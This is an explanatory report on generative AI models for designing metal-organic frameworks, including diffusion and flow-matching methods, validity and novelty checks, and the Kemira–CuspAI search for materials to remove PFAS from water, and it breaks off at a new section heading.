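A crystal repeats in every direction, so a computer needs to store only its unit cell, the smallest box whose copies fill the crystal. *Generative models for crystalline materials* (Metni, Ruple et al., 2025) describes a cell by three edge lengths, three angles and the atoms inside it. Each atom has an element and a position, usually written as a fraction of the way along each edge.

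Fu and colleagues worked with 304,000 hypothetical MOFs that average 185 atoms per cell, while earlier diffusion models for crystals had handled fewer than 20. Placing 185 atoms takes 555 coordinates and a choice of element for each atom, and a few misplaced carbons can ruin a linker. Fu and colleagues therefore built MOFDiff, a model that treats each node or linker as a single object. The average cell then contains about seven objects, which need 21 coordinates. The model represents each object's type as a list of 32 numbers, and similar objects have similar lists.

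Training starts with known structures. The program adds random noise to the positions and types until nothing of the original remains. A common formula for this is:

x = a × s + b × n

Here s is the known structure written as numbers, n is the noise, and x is the mixture of the two. Over many steps, the weight on the structure, a, falls from 1 to 0, and the weight on the noise, b, rises from 0 to 1. A neural network receives x and the step number and estimates the noise. Because the program added the noise itself, it can compare each estimate with the actual noise and adjust the network.

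To generate a new crystal, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise the network estimates, and repeats. The steps have to be small because a very noisy structure could have come from many different crystals, and the network's best estimate is an average over all of them. As the program removes more noise, fewer crystals remain possible.

MOFDiff draws a random list of numbers called a latent vector. A network uses it to predict the dimensions of the cell and the number of building blocks. The program scatters that many blocks at random in the cell, and the diffusion model arranges them. The program then replaces each block with the most similar one in the training data. An assembly program rotates the blocks until their connection points meet, and a force field makes the final adjustments to the atoms and the cell.

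Flow matching is a newer relative of diffusion. It replaces the gradual addition of noise with a direct path from a random starting point to a known structure:

x = (1 − t) × n + t × s

As t goes from 0 to 1, x moves from noise to structure at the constant velocity s − n. The network learns to estimate this velocity, and the program follows the estimates to generate a new structure. *Robust and Efficient AI Frameworks for Scalable Material Design and Property Prediction* (2026) notes that the starting points can come from any distribution, so a model can begin, for example, with cell sizes typical of real MOFs.

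An atom that leaves a repeating cell through one face re-enters through the opposite one, so the shortest path between two positions may cross a face. If an atom starts 0.9 of the way along an edge and its target is at 0.1, subtraction gives a move of −0.8, but the shorter move is +0.2, through the face. One form of flow matching accounts for this wrapping in its paths. According to *CrysLDM* (2026), this form suits crystals well and typically needs far fewer steps than diffusion.

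### Steering the output towards a property

Without guidance, these models produce structures that resemble their training data, whether or not those structures are useful. MOFDiff adds a network that predicts a property, such as how much carbon dioxide a framework can capture and release, directly from the latent vector. The program adjusts the vector to raise the prediction, then generates a MOF from the result. This takes much less computation than simulating every structure, but the predictor only approximates the simulated values it was trained on. Searching for the highest predictions also tends to find the largest overestimates, so the selected structures still need to be simulated.

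Other models take the requirement as an input. During training they receive each structure with a description of it, and during generation the user supplies only a description. MOFFUSION, which generates the shape of the pores first and then fills in the atoms, accepts a surface area, a metal, a network or a line of text. Mofasa, which Šimkus and colleagues built at the company Orbital, accepts a chemical formula or a full diagram of the bonds between atoms.

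Both approaches need suitable training examples. Duan and colleagues compare eight AI models for MOFs. Most of those with a stated target are for carbon dioxide or hydrogen, and none is for a pollutant in water. Targeting PFOS, PFBS or GenX would require data on how strongly many different frameworks bind each compound in water that contains other dissolved substances.

### Building blocks or individual atoms

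Working with whole blocks keeps the chemistry inside each node and linker intact. About 30% of MOFDiff's structures were both valid and new, according to Duan and colleagues. But every block is rigid and comes from the training data, so the structures are new only in how their blocks fit together.

Some of the same researchers loosened this restriction in *Building-Block Aware Generative Modeling for 3D Crystals of Metal Organic Frameworks* (2025). Their diffusion model generates the atoms of each block and takes the network as an input. It readily produced MOFs with 1,000 atoms in the unit cell. The researchers made one of the model's top-ranked designs, a zinc framework with a sulfur-containing linker, and confirmed it by X-ray diffraction, heating tests and nitrogen adsorption.

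*Flexible MOF Generation with Torsion-Aware Flow Matching* (Kim, Kim and Ahn, 2025) presents MOFFlow-2, which can generate new linkers. A language model first writes the MOF's nodes and linkers in SMILES, a text notation for molecules. Standard chemistry software then turns each linker into a rough three-dimensional shape. The metal nodes come from a small library, since the dataset contains only seven or eight types, so MOFFlow-2 can't generate new ones. Finally, a flow-matching model predicts the position and orientation of each node and linker, the twist around each bond that can rotate, and the dimensions of the cell.

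All-atom models generate every atom and the cell together instead of choosing from a parts list, so they can produce a new node or network as easily as a new linker. Mofasa, published in December 2025, was the first to do this for large MOFs, with up to 500 atoms per cell. An encoder compresses each training structure into a set of numbers, a diffusion model learns to generate new sets, and a decoder turns these into atomic structures. Memory use rises with the square of the number of atoms, which makes it difficult to go beyond 500.

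The main difficulty with all-atom generation is that atoms have no natural order. During training, the program has to pair each random starting point with an atom in the target crystal, and a slight shift in the starting points can change the pairing completely. *GLASS* (Kraß, Moosavi and Niepert, 2026) tested how much this matters by training models to reproduce a single fixed grid of points. Larger and denser grids needed far more training, and several runs still failed after a million steps. A model with a fixed, numbered slot for each point learned every grid within 100 steps. The paper's crystal generator uses such slots. It first generates a list of 64 numbers that describes a whole MOF, then decodes all the atoms at once.

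Some models lie between the two approaches. *AtomMOF* (2026) predicts the position of every atom and the shape of the cell, but the user supplies the building blocks. This gives up some freedom in exchange for reliability. Mofasa's results illustrate the same trade-off. Only about 5% of its 500-atom structures pass the geometric checks when it runs without guidance, compared with more than 40% when it is given the formula and the bonds.

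### Combining generation with simulation

A generator can produce structures much faster than accurate simulations can assess them. *MOFA* (Yan, Hudson and colleagues, 2025) connects generation and simulation in a continuous loop that searches for MOFs to capture carbon dioxide. Its generator is a diffusion model originally built for drug design and retrained to produce linkers. The system inserts these linkers into frameworks with preselected metal nodes, then puts the frameworks through tests that take increasing amounts of computation. It retrains the generator on linkers from the best frameworks and repeats the process.

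| Stage in MOFA | Share remaining | Time per structure |
|---|---|---|
| Generate a linker | 100% of linkers | 0.4 seconds |
| Add hydrogen and check the linker | 22.8% of linkers | 0.1 seconds |
| Assemble the MOF and check distances | 99.9% of MOFs | 3 seconds |
| Check geometry and bonds | 15.2% of MOFs | 20 seconds |
| Simulate stability | 8.6% of MOFs | 3.4 minutes |
| Refine the cell with quantum mechanics | 0.03% of MOFs | 25 minutes on two nodes |
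| Estimate carbon dioxide uptake | 0.03% of MOFs | 35 minutes |

The drop to 0.03% probably reflects limited computing time more than failed tests, because only the most stable frameworks go on to the calculations that need the most computing. The main run took three hours on 450 nodes, with 1,800 graphics processors in total, of the Polaris supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. Yan and colleagues report that it produced 114 MOFs an hour with competitive carbon dioxide capacities.

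Retraining seems to have helped. After 90 minutes on 32 nodes, the system had found 313 stable frameworks with retraining and 133 without. On 64 nodes, it had found 641 with retraining and 393 without. But without retraining, doubling the nodes almost tripled the number of stable frameworks, so results may vary a lot between runs and the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The system tests stability by simulating each framework for half a nanosecond, and counts it as stable if its shape changes by less than 10%. The uptake calculation treats the framework as rigid. Yan and colleagues synthesized none of the designs, and only hope to connect the system to robotic laboratories in the future.

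### The agent system of April 2025

A system called MOFGen went further and led to new crystals in the laboratory. Its developers included Omar Yaghi, who shared the Nobel Prize for MOFs later that year. The system divides the work among several agents, programs that each do one part of the task and pass on the result. A language model coordinates them. A user can ask it for a number of structures without further conditions, or specify a metal node or a chemical composition.

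According to Duan and colleagues, a language model first proposes the composition of a new MOF. Šimkus and colleagues add that it directs the generation of linkers, written as SMILES text. A diffusion model then generates the three-dimensional crystal. Quantum-chemical calculations adjust the atoms and eliminate poor candidates, and further screening selects designs that a laboratory should be able to make.

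MOFGen generated hundreds of thousands of structures, and the researchers made five of them. They used a robotic platform to try many reaction conditions systematically, because the same ingredients can form a different solid, or none, depending on the solvent, temperature and proportions. Some of the syntheses took only a few days. Duan and colleagues write that making and evaluating a predicted MOF by hand can take months.

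Duan and colleagues do not report how many designs they attempted, so their five successes do not give a success rate. They also chose designs that looked easy to make, so the result is little evidence of whether the others could be made. It does show that a series of AI models can get from a request to a real framework when ease of synthesis is one of the selection criteria. *Large language model agents accelerate inverse design of metal-organic frameworks* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, July 2026) applied language-model agents to MOFs for separating gases, again a different problem from capturing PFAS in water.

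### What counts as valid

The most common test of validity is a program called MOFChecker. It checks that a structure contains carbon, hydrogen and a metal, that no atoms overlap, and that atoms have a plausible number of neighbours. It also checks for implausible charges and for stray molecules in the pores. A structure that fails any of these checks counts as invalid.

Mofasa learned from QMOF, a database of some 14,000 MOFs. About 20% of them fail the test, so a score of about 80% would match the training data. Some of the failing structures contain real errors, but Šimkus and colleagues also warn that a small deviation can make the program reject a physically reasonable structure.

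| Model | What it generates | Largest size | Pass MOFChecker | Valid, new and unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOFDiff | Arrangements of known blocks | Training data under 20 blocks | – | About 30% valid and new, by other checks |
| MOFFlow-2 | New linkers, then the arrangement of blocks | – | 38.8% | – |
| Mofasa | All atoms | 500 atoms | 52.9% | 40% |
| GLASS | All atoms | 150 atoms | 74.8% | 8.8% |

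The table's scores for MOFFlow-2 and Mofasa come from models trained on different data. When trained on the same family of hypothetical MOFs as MOFFlow-2, Mofasa scored 44.8%, only six points higher than MOFFlow-2. Adjusting the atoms' positions after generation to lower the structure's energy raised Mofasa's score on QMOF to 59.9%.

MOFChecker also does not detect patterns that appear only across many structures. About 95% of Mofasa's crystals belong to the least symmetrical class, compared with 54% of the training data. Their pores also tend to be too small, and more of them have no pore space that a nitrogen molecule can reach. This would be a serious fault in a PFAS adsorbent, since a PFOS molecule is much larger than a nitrogen molecule.

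### Why novelty depends on the comparison

A structure counts as new if it matches nothing in a chosen database, usually the model's training set. Šimkus and colleagues compare structures by MOFid, a line of text that records a structure's nodes, linkers and network, and whether several networks interpenetrate. Of 100,000 sampled structures, 40% were valid, different from one another and absent from the training set. This share could not have exceeded about 70%, because MOFid cannot process some MOFs and others fail MOFChecker.

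The researchers then searched larger databases of experimental MOFs for the new components. Mofasa had generated 76 networks that were not in its training data, but half of them (38) were already known from real MOFs, as were 437 of its 5,158 new nodes (8.5%). These matches are good evidence that the model can generalise, because it generated structures that chemists had made but that were missing from its training data.

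Only 0.5% of the nearly 110,000 new linkers appeared in the experimental databases. Šimkus and colleagues attribute this to the enormous variety of possible organic molecules. That is plausible, but the figure would also be low if many of the generated linkers were unrealistic.

The number of structures that count as new depends as much on the method of comparison as on the database. When Kraß and colleagues compared the positions of the atoms, 98.3% of the valid structures from GLASS matched a training structure, and only about 1.3% of everything it generated was both valid and new. Under the MOFid rules, the figure was 8.8%, even though that count also excludes duplicates. MOFid can give a slightly distorted copy of a known MOF a new identifier.

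Accuracy and novelty often work against each other. In tests of GLASS on small inorganic crystals, extending training from 50,000 to a million steps raised validity to the level of the training data but cut the share of structures that were both valid and new from 45% to 3%. A high validity score may therefore mean only that a model reproduces its training data well.

Claims about performance also depend on what the designs are compared with. Duan and colleagues write that MOFA found candidates in the top 10% of a benchmark of 137,652 hypothetical MOFs. Yan and colleagues specify that the ranking uses a subset of 4,547 MOFs with similar structures. One of their designs was among the best five in that subset, and ten others were in the top 10%. A count of new designs, such as the 5,000 or more that Kemira and CuspAI announced, is hard to interpret without knowing which database the designs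 were checked against and what counted as a match.

### Why a valid structure may be impossible to make

A structure file gives the positions of atoms in a finished crystal but not the steps for making it. The linker may need a long and expensive synthesis, or there may be no practical way to make it. In the journal version of their review, *The rise of generative AI for metal-organic framework design and synthesis* (2026), Duan and colleagues caution that the flexible linkers MOFFlow-2 can design may be difficult to work with.

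Even with the right linker, a chemist has only indirect control over the node, a metal cluster that forms in the reaction mixture. The conditions there largely determine how many metal atoms the cluster contains and how many linkers it can hold. The intended node may never form, or it may join with the linker into a different network that is more stable or forms faster. Some frameworks form as planned but collapse when the solvent leaves their pores.

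Simulation can identify some of these failures. Šimkus and colleagues simulated 1,000 of Mofasa's structures at finite temperature. In 36, the atoms never settled into a stable starting arrangement, and another 47 expanded so rapidly that the simulation failed. Of the remaining 917, 91% (about 83% of the original 1,000) changed in volume by less than 10%. But these simulations covered only 50 trillionths of a second and started from the finished framework, so they do not show whether the crystal would form.

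Errors in the training data add to the problem. Duan and colleagues cite a finding that more than 40% of the MOFs in widely used simulation databases have incorrect oxidation states, meaning that the charges assigned to their metal atoms are chemically implausible. A model can learn these errors and repeat them in structures that look geometrically sound.

A design that can be synthesized may still be unsuitable for use in water. The zinc framework from the building-block-aware model, for example, depends on zinc-carboxylate bonds, which are among the less water-resistant types.

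## The 2025 partnership and what Kemira asked for

On 9 July 2025 Kemira and CuspAI announced that they would use AI to look for new materials, starting with one that removes PFAS from water. Kemira sold water-treatment chemicals and had recently started regenerating activated carbon. CuspAI was about a year old and had worked mainly on MOFs for capturing carbon dioxide. Kemira set five requirements for the new material, which the companies did not publish until they released their results in May 2026. Only one of the five included a numerical limit, which is much looser than the strictest legal limits.

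### Kemira and its carbon business

Kemira began in 1920 as a Finnish state company that made sulphuric acid and phosphate fertilizer, and it has focused on water chemistry since 2008. Kemira's *Annual Review 2024* (2025) reports revenue of €2.9 billion, about 4,700 employees and a goal of doubling the water business. Its main water products include coagulants, which make fine particles and phosphorus clump together so that treatment plants can remove them. Coagulants remove very little dissolved PFAS, so Kemira needed another technology for customers who had to meet PFAS limits.

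Kemira chose activated carbon. In June 2024 it agreed to buy a plant in Purton, England, that regenerates used carbon, a process the industry calls reactivation. The plant had nine employees and annual revenue of a few million euros, according to Water Online's *Kemira Expands Its Water Treatment Offering To Include Activated Carbon* (2024). By 2025 it was running near full capacity. That September Kemira approved a second plant, in Helsingborg, Sweden, which it expects to open in the second half of 2027 (Kemira, 2025). It also plans to open a plant in Tarragona, Spain, at the end of 2029, at a cost of about €20 million, and in August 2026 it bought an Italian reactivation company (Kemira, 2026).

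Kemira said it was working with CuspAI to find out whether AI could lead to "more selective and even longer-lasting alternatives" to carbon. It did not elaborate, but an interview in *Kemira Strengthens Circular Water Solutions Amid Rising PFAS Regulations* (Faulkner, 2026) suggests some commercial reasons. Tuija Pohjolainen-Hiltunen, who runs the water business, said that energy, freight and stricter environmental rules were raising the price of new carbon, that coconut shortages in Southeast Asia had caused price spikes, and that utilities work to tight replacement schedules. She was arguing for reactivating used carbon and did not mention CuspAI, but the same pressures would make a longer-lasting adsorbent attractive.

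Such an adsorbent would also compete with Kemira's own plants, which earn money each time a utility's carbon fills up. A MOF could not go through those plants' furnaces, because the heat would destroy its organic linkers. Kemira may have decided that it would rather sell any replacement for carbon itself, but it has not said so.

On 10 July 2025, the day after the partnership announcement, Kemira lowered its revenue and profit forecasts for the year. In its half-year report, Kemira (2025) blamed weak demand, particularly for packaging and pulp, and a weaker dollar, but still expected the water-treatment market to grow in every region.

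### CuspAI before the partnership

Chad Edwards and Max Welling founded CuspAI in Cambridge, England, in 2024. Edwards, a chemist, had worked on partnerships at the quantum-computing company Quantinuum. Welling, a physicist and professor of machine learning at the University of Amsterdam, had been a vice president at Qualcomm and then Microsoft. *The ‘Godfather of AI’ quit Google a year ago* (Hogg, 2024) reports that the company launched publicly in June 2024 with $30 million from investors and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as an adviser.

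CuspAI's first goal was to design materials that absorb carbon dioxide from the air. With Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology, it helped create OpenDAC, a dataset of more than 100 million data points on such materials. According to The Economist, CuspAI built an early model by taking one of Meta's Llama language models, with 5 to 8 billion parameters, and training it further on quantum-mechanical simulations and scientific papers, including some that describe how to make materials. The aim was to design a MOF suited to any given climate, since one that works in humid air at sea level may not work somewhere high and dry.

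Some of this experience probably carried over to PFAS, such as knowledge of how MOFs fit together and which ones chemists can make. The binding data would have been much less useful, because carbon dioxide is a small, uncharged molecule that a MOF captures from air, whereas PFOS in water is a large negative ion surrounded by water molecules and other ions.

Welling said in *Startup aiming to build AI models for chemistry adds two AI ‘godfathers’* (Kahn, 2025) that partners would make and test the materials, while CuspAI would keep part of the intellectual property and earn licence fees and royalties. Kemira and CuspAI have not said whether their agreement works this way.

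In September 2025, two months after the Kemira announcement, CuspAI raised another $100 million. The venture capital firm New Enterprise Associates and Singapore's state investor Temasek led the round, and the investment arms of Nvidia and Samsung took part. Kahn (2025), in *AI for chemistry startup CuspAI raises $100 million*, reports that the company had about 30 employees and, according to one source, was valued at $520 million. Investors valued the company at $2.6 billion by July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Kleiner Perkins and NEA on CuspAI Series B* (2026).

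### Six months instead of a decade

Water Online's *Kemira and CuspAI Forge Strategic Partnership to Pioneer AI-Driven Materials Innovation* (2025) reproduces the companies' July 2025 announcement in full. The companies said that discovering a material can take up to a decade and that AI can shorten this to as little as six months. That would be 20 times faster, but in its company description at the end of the announcement, CuspAI claims only "up to 10x faster". The work would initially be done on computers, and Kemira's staff would learn to use AI along the way. The companies did not name any target compounds, mention MOFs or disclose what Kemira would pay.

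They also did not define where discovery ends. If it ends with a computer design, six months is plausible, but comparing that with a decade is misleading if the decade includes making and testing the material. Kemira is more careful in its *Annual Review 2025* (2026), where it aims to cut only the "screening and discovery phase" from years to months.

In September 2025, Edwards told Kahn that CuspAI had already shown it could go from a customer's request to a completely new material that met the specifications within six months, and that the time might fall to one or two months within two years. He did not identify the material. CuspAI had said in March that an unnamed speciality chemicals company was making and testing prototypes of its first designs, but gave no results.

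### Removal below one part per billion

Kemira asked for materials that remove specific PFAS "at sub-parts-per-billion concentrations", according to its press release of 21 May 2026. This seems more likely to describe the water entering the filter than the water leaving it, because the companies also write of removing PFAS "at trace concentrations", and polluted drinking-water sources often contain less than 1 ppb. If so, Kemira has not published a target for how much PFAS may remain after treatment.

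As a target for treated water, 1 ppb would be far too high for two of the three compounds under the US limits of 2024:

| Legal benchmark | Level | How 1 ppb compares |
|---|---|---|
| US limit for PFOS | 4 ppt | 250 times higher |
| US limit for GenX | 10 ppt | 100 times higher |
| EU limit for the sum of 20 PFAS, including PFOS and PFBS | 100 ppt | 10 times higher |
| PFBS divisor in the US mixture index | 2,000 ppt | Half |

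To test this requirement, a chemist would shake the material in water at several PFAS concentrations below 1 ppb and measure how much PFAS stays dissolved. If one gram has to clean 100 litres of water containing 1 ppb, roughly what each gram of carbon treats in a long-lasting bed, it needs to hold only 0.1 milligrams of PFAS, but it has to do so when there is almost no PFAS left in the water.

A computer can estimate this from the binding free energy, ΔG, which is more negative for stronger binding. The binding constant K in the Langmuir equation is proportional to exp(−ΔG/RT), where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. At 25 °C, K rises tenfold for every 5.7 kilojoules per mole of extra binding strength. For a material to hold as much PFOS at 4 ppt as it would at 1 ppb, K has to be 250 times larger, which takes about 14 kilojoules per mole. Calculations for charged molecules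 in water can easily be wrong by that much. They may therefore be useful for ranking similar frameworks but not for determining whether any would meet the legal limit.

### Stability and environmental compatibility

Kemira also required the material to be stable in water. To test this, a chemist would soak the crystals, use X-ray diffraction to check that their structure is intact, measure any loss of surface area, and look for dissolved metal and linker in the water. The result depends on how long the test lasts and what is in the water, including the chlorine that many utilities add.

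Simulations can estimate how much energy it takes for water to displace a linker from a metal node and show whether a framework distorts when its pores fill with water. They usually cover only nanoseconds, so they cannot capture slow damage over months. A computer search therefore has to rely partly on rules from experience, such as preferring zirconium to zinc. Kemira has not published the acidity the material must withstand, how long it must last or how much metal it may release.

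"Environmentally compatible" is the vaguest of the five requirements. It could cover toxic metals in the nodes, harmful solvents used to make the material, the energy needed to make it, or disposal of the used adsorbent. A chemist would need leaching and toxicity tests for some of these and a life-cycle assessment for others. In *Fungal chitin nanofibril-MOF hybrids for PFAS remediation in water*, Dutta, Azpitarte Aretxabaleta and colleagues weigh performance against sustainability for an adsorbent that combines a MOF with fungal fibres.

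Some of this is easy to automate. For example, a program can reject every design that contains cadmium. But it can only roughly predict a new linker's toxicity from its structure, and it needs a recipe to work out the impact of manufacturing.

Fluorinated groups can help a MOF capture PFAS by strengthening binding, but some would make the linker itself a PFAS, and the linker could end up in the water if the framework broke down. The companies have not said whether they allowed fluorinated linkers.

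### Synthesizability and cost

Making a material once in the laboratory is the basic test of synthesizability. The chemist has to confirm that the crystal has the intended structure, then show that others can repeat the synthesis with a reasonable yield. Kemira's chief executive, Antti Salminen, used the word "manufacturable", which suggests a higher standard. Tarragona's water consortium uses 2,240 cubic metres of activated carbon, according to Invest in Spain's *Kemira to build Tarragona carbon reactivation plant*. At half a tonne per cubic metre, that is about 1,100 tonnes for one water supplier. A faster adsorbent could work in smaller vessels, but a large utility would probably still need many tonnes.

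Before anyone makes a material, a computer can check whether its linker is on sale, count the steps needed to make the linker, and compare the design with frameworks chemists have already made. CuspAI knew that ease of manufacture was a weak point in the field. Kahn reports that chemists had criticised earlier AI projects for proposing materials too difficult or expensive to mass-produce. These projects included Google DeepMind's GNoME, which proposed 380,000 stable materials. In March 2025 CuspAI was still trying to develop a model to judge ease of manufacture. By September, Edwards was describing its generative models as "synthesis-aware", but he gave no success rate.

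Kemira's last requirement was that the material be cost-effective. The price per kilogram matters less than the cost of each cubic metre of treated water:

cost per cubic metre = (purchase + regeneration + disposal) / total volume treated

If a MOF costs 20 times as much per kilogram as carbon and the other costs per kilogram rise in proportion, each kilogram has to treat 20 times as much water over its life to break even. Cheaper regeneration or smaller vessels would lower that multiple. A computer can add up the prices of the metal and the linker, but yield, solvent recovery and the cost of turning powder into durable grains are hard to predict before anyone has made the material. Kemira has not said what cost it would accept or whether it would compare that cost with new carbon or with reactivated carbon, which is usually cheaper.

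The published list doesn't include how fast the material takes up PFAS or whether it can be regenerated, both of which would strongly affect cost. Kemira may have included them in a fuller private specification.

### Why these three molecules make a demanding set

The companies call PFOS, PFBS and GenX "priority" molecules without explaining why, so the reasons given here are inferred. PFOS is an obvious target because both US and EU limits cover it. Carbon captures PFBS and GenX less well, so a new adsorbent could improve most on Kemira's existing business by capturing those two. The commercial case for GenX is weaker because its US limit was already in doubt and Kemira's carbon plants are all in Europe, where the limit on 20 compounds does not cover GenX.

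The three targets may also help predict whether a material will capture other PFAS. PFHxS has the same head as PFOS and PFBS, and its tail is shorter than that of PFOS but longer than that of PFBS. PFOA has a long tail like PFOS and a carboxylate head like GenX. A material that captures all three targets therefore has a good chance of capturing PFHxS and PFOA, though only a test could confirm it. The targets are a poor guide to even smaller PFAS, such as trifluoroacetate.

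A material designed for one of the three compounds may work less well for the others. A narrow pore that closely fits the straight tail of PFBS may be too tight for the branch in GenX, while a wider pore gives PFBS less contact with the walls. A metal site that binds the carboxylate of GenX well may hold the sulfonates less firmly. Positive charges attract all three compounds, but also sulfate and chloride. In a mixture, PFOS may occupy sites where PFBS would otherwise bind.

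The brief was much harder to meet if a single material had to capture all three compounds. The companies reported property data for all three, so they could have ranked each design by its weakest result. They could also have picked the best designs for each compound separately, but a utility might then need two or three adsorbents in the same filter.

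## How a search of 300 trillion structures can yield 20 candidates

The 300 trillion figure is more likely the number of structures that a set of building blocks could form, because CuspAI cannot have simulated that many frameworks in six months. A search of such a space examines only a tiny part of it. The companies have said little about how they narrowed that space to 5,000 designs and then to 20 candidates. Open research on similar searches shows the usual steps and how wrong their predictions can be. In a 2026 search for frameworks that capture a four-carbon PFAS, a more accurate calculation cut the predicted selectivity of every finalist by a factor of 5,000 or more.

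### What the companies disclosed

Kemira's press release of 21 May 2026 is inconsistent about what was done with the 300 trillion structures. According to the release, the project "explored" a design space of that size, CuspAI's platform was "searching" it, and a "record amount of structures was evaluated", but the release doesn't give the number evaluated. WaterWorld's *Kemira and CuspAI use generative AI to develop new PFAS removal materials* reports that the project "evaluated" all 300 trillion.

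The 5,000 or more new designs come with property data for PFOS, PFBS and GenX, which makes at least 15,000 pairs of framework and molecule. The companies have not said what the properties are. They could be binding energies, simulated uptake at a given concentration or quick estimates from a trained model, and these differ greatly in reliability. The companies also say they found new functional groups (small clusters of atoms attached to a framework) that might be useful in other adsorbents.

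The 20 or so candidates are the designs the companies chose for further development, and the press release does not say that anyone had made them. Two months later, CuspAI called them "validated novel candidates for further testing and validation" in a release that North American Clean Energy reprinted as *CuspAI Launches ‘AI Materials Foundry’ a Global Network to Accelerate Breakthrough Discoveries*. "Validated" probably means that they passed CuspAI's own calculations.

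In *Searching the Space of All Possible Materials*, a February 2026 Latent Space podcast, CuspAI co-founder Max Welling outlined the company's general method, whose overall design he called "not rocket science". A generative model proposes candidates, and a series of simulations then tests them. The first simulations need little computation and remove the obviously useless designs. Later ones need more computation and narrow the candidates to a small number. Experiments had so far come at the end, although Welling wanted to use them throughout the search.

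### kUPS, UMA and MIRA

CuspAI has since named three tools that fit this outline. The first, kUPS, is an open-source toolkit for simulating molecules and materials. It can run thousands of independent simulations at once on a graphics processor, according to CuspAI's *kUPS* (2026).

UMA (Universal Model for Atoms), from Meta's AI research laboratory, is a machine-learned interatomic potential. It is trained on quantum-mechanical calculations, and it takes the positions of a set of atoms and returns their energy and the forces on them. In a simulation, kUPS moves the atoms, and UMA is one of several potentials that can supply the forces. SiliconANGLE's *AI materials science startup CuspAI raises $450M in funding* (2026) instead describes UMA as working at the level of atoms and kUPS at the level of molecules.

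MIRA is an AI agent that coordinates the process. The user specifies the properties a material needs. MIRA generates candidates, predicts the properties of up to millions of them, and selects the most promising. It then plans how to make them, sends the work to a suitable laboratory, and uses the results to improve later predictions.

Neither company has said whether the Kemira project used kUPS, UMA or MIRA. The July release credits CuspAI with the Kemira results but does not name the software, and it says CuspAI's new research network "will leverage" UMA.

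The public version of kUPS would also need changes before it could predict how much PFAS a framework takes up from water. CuspAI's *Packaged Simulations* describes an adsorption tool for rigid molecules at a given gas pressure, with built-in shapes for small molecules such as carbon dioxide, methane, water and nitrogen. PFOS, by contrast, is a long, charged molecule dissolved in a liquid. The tool also calculates energy only with simple classical formulas, though other parts of the toolkit work with UMA and similar models. Users can recombine those parts, and CuspAI may have private versions that do more.

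### Why 300 trillion is the size of the space

Simulating 300 trillion structures in six months would require finishing about 19 million every second. MOFA, the carbon dioxide search that ran on the Polaris supercomputer, took 35 minutes to estimate the uptake of one framework. At that rate, one machine would need about 20 billion years to simulate all 300 trillion, and finishing in six months would require about 40 billion machines.

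Some kinds of evaluation need much less computing. A small neural network could ignore the atoms and score each structure from a short code for its node, linker and network. If one graphics processor could score a million codes a second, about 20 processors could cover the whole space in six months. "Evaluated" could be literally true in that weak sense. But the scores would be crude, and there would be little reason to calculate all of them when a generative model can generate promising designs directly. Even if CuspAI predicted the properties of 10 million structures, that would be only one in 30 million of the total.

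The 2021 search for methane-storage MOFs, by researchers at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, covered a space of similar size. *Computational Screening of Trillions of Metal-Organic Frameworks for High-Performance Methane Storage* combines a trained predictor with an evolutionary algorithm. Such algorithms start with random designs, keep the best-scoring ones, swap parts between them, make a few random changes and repeat. From more than 100 trillion possible MOFs, the search found 964 with a predicted working capacity above 200 cubic centimetres of methane per cubic centimetre of material. For 96 of them, the prediction exceeded the record of 208.

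Adding functional groups to the linkers quickly takes the number of combinations from millions to trillions. The counts below are invented, since CuspAI has not published its own:

| Part of the framework | Choices | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Metal node | 60 | 60 |
| Linker without its side groups | 5,000 | 300,000 |
| Functional groups, 10 options at each of 6 positions on the linker | 1,000,000 | 300 billion |
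| Network | 1,000 | 300 trillion |

Adding a seventh position for functional groups would raise the total to 3,000 trillion, and removing one would lower it to 30 trillion. Either change is quick to make and would not affect the quality of the search. The total also includes many impossible structures, such as those that put a node holding twelve linkers in a network whose junctions have only four connections. Some entries are duplicates, such as structures that differ only in having the same linker turned end to end.

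In their notes to editors, the companies estimate that there are "hundreds of trillions" of possible MOFs. They give a similar figure for this project's search, so 300 trillion may be an estimate for MOFs in general. No such estimate is definitive. *MOFSimBench* (Kraß, Huang and Moosavi, 2025) calls the design space of MOFs infinite, which is fair if linkers can be any size.

CuspAI's 5,000 designs are probably those that remained after some filtering by predicted properties, because a generative model can produce many more. When researchers sampled 100,000 structures from Mofasa, about 40,000 were valid, new and different from one another. Five thousand designs are also few enough to simulate properly. At 35 minutes for each of the 15,000 pairs of framework and molecule, 100 machines would finish in under four days. Simulations in liquid water could easily take a hundred times longer, but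 1,000 machines could still complete them in about five weeks.

### How a computer estimates adsorption

The simplest adsorption simulation places one molecule in an empty framework and calculates how strongly the framework attracts it. *Accelerating Materials Discovery with CUDA*, by Simon, Kim and colleagues, explains the procedure for methane. The program picks a random point in the crystal's unit cell, places the molecule there and adds up its interaction energies with the surrounding atoms. It records the result, removes the molecule and repeats the process at hundreds of thousands of other random points. If the molecule is not round, the program also gives it a random orientation each time.

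These trial insertions give the Henry coefficient:

K_H = average of exp(−E/RT) / RT

E is the interaction energy, which is negative when the framework attracts the molecule. R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. At low pressure, the amount of gas adsorbed is K_H multiplied by the pressure.

At 25 °C, RT is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole. If the molecule lands on top of a framework atom, E is large and positive, so the exponential is nearly zero. In the middle of a wide pore, E is close to zero, so the exponential is about 1. In a snug pocket where E is −30 kilojoules per mole, the exponential is about 180,000. If one insertion in 1,000 lands in such a pocket and the rest land in open space, the average is about 181, of which the pocket contributes about 180.

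At −80 kilojoules per mole, typical of the strongest PFAS binding in these calculations, the exponential is about 100 trillion. The few insertions that happen to bind this strongly then determine the result, so the program needs a very large number of attempts. The exponential also magnifies any error in the energy.

The Henry coefficient doesn't account for crowding because it is calculated with never more than one molecule in the pores. Grand canonical Monte Carlo simulation accounts for crowding by letting the number of molecules change. At each step, the program randomly tries to shift or rotate a molecule, remove one and reinsert it elsewhere, insert a new one, or delete one. It always accepts a shift or rotation that lowers the energy. It accepts one that raises the energy by ΔE with a probability of exp(−ΔE/RT), which is one in ten for an increase of 5.7 kilojoules per mole.

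For insertions and deletions, the probability also depends on the pressure of the gas outside, so higher pressure fills more of the pores. After enough moves, the number of molecules fluctuates around a steady average, which is the predicted uptake. Repeating the simulation at several pressures gives a curve of uptake against pressure, and including a second kind of molecule shows how the two compete.

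### Classical and machine-learned potentials

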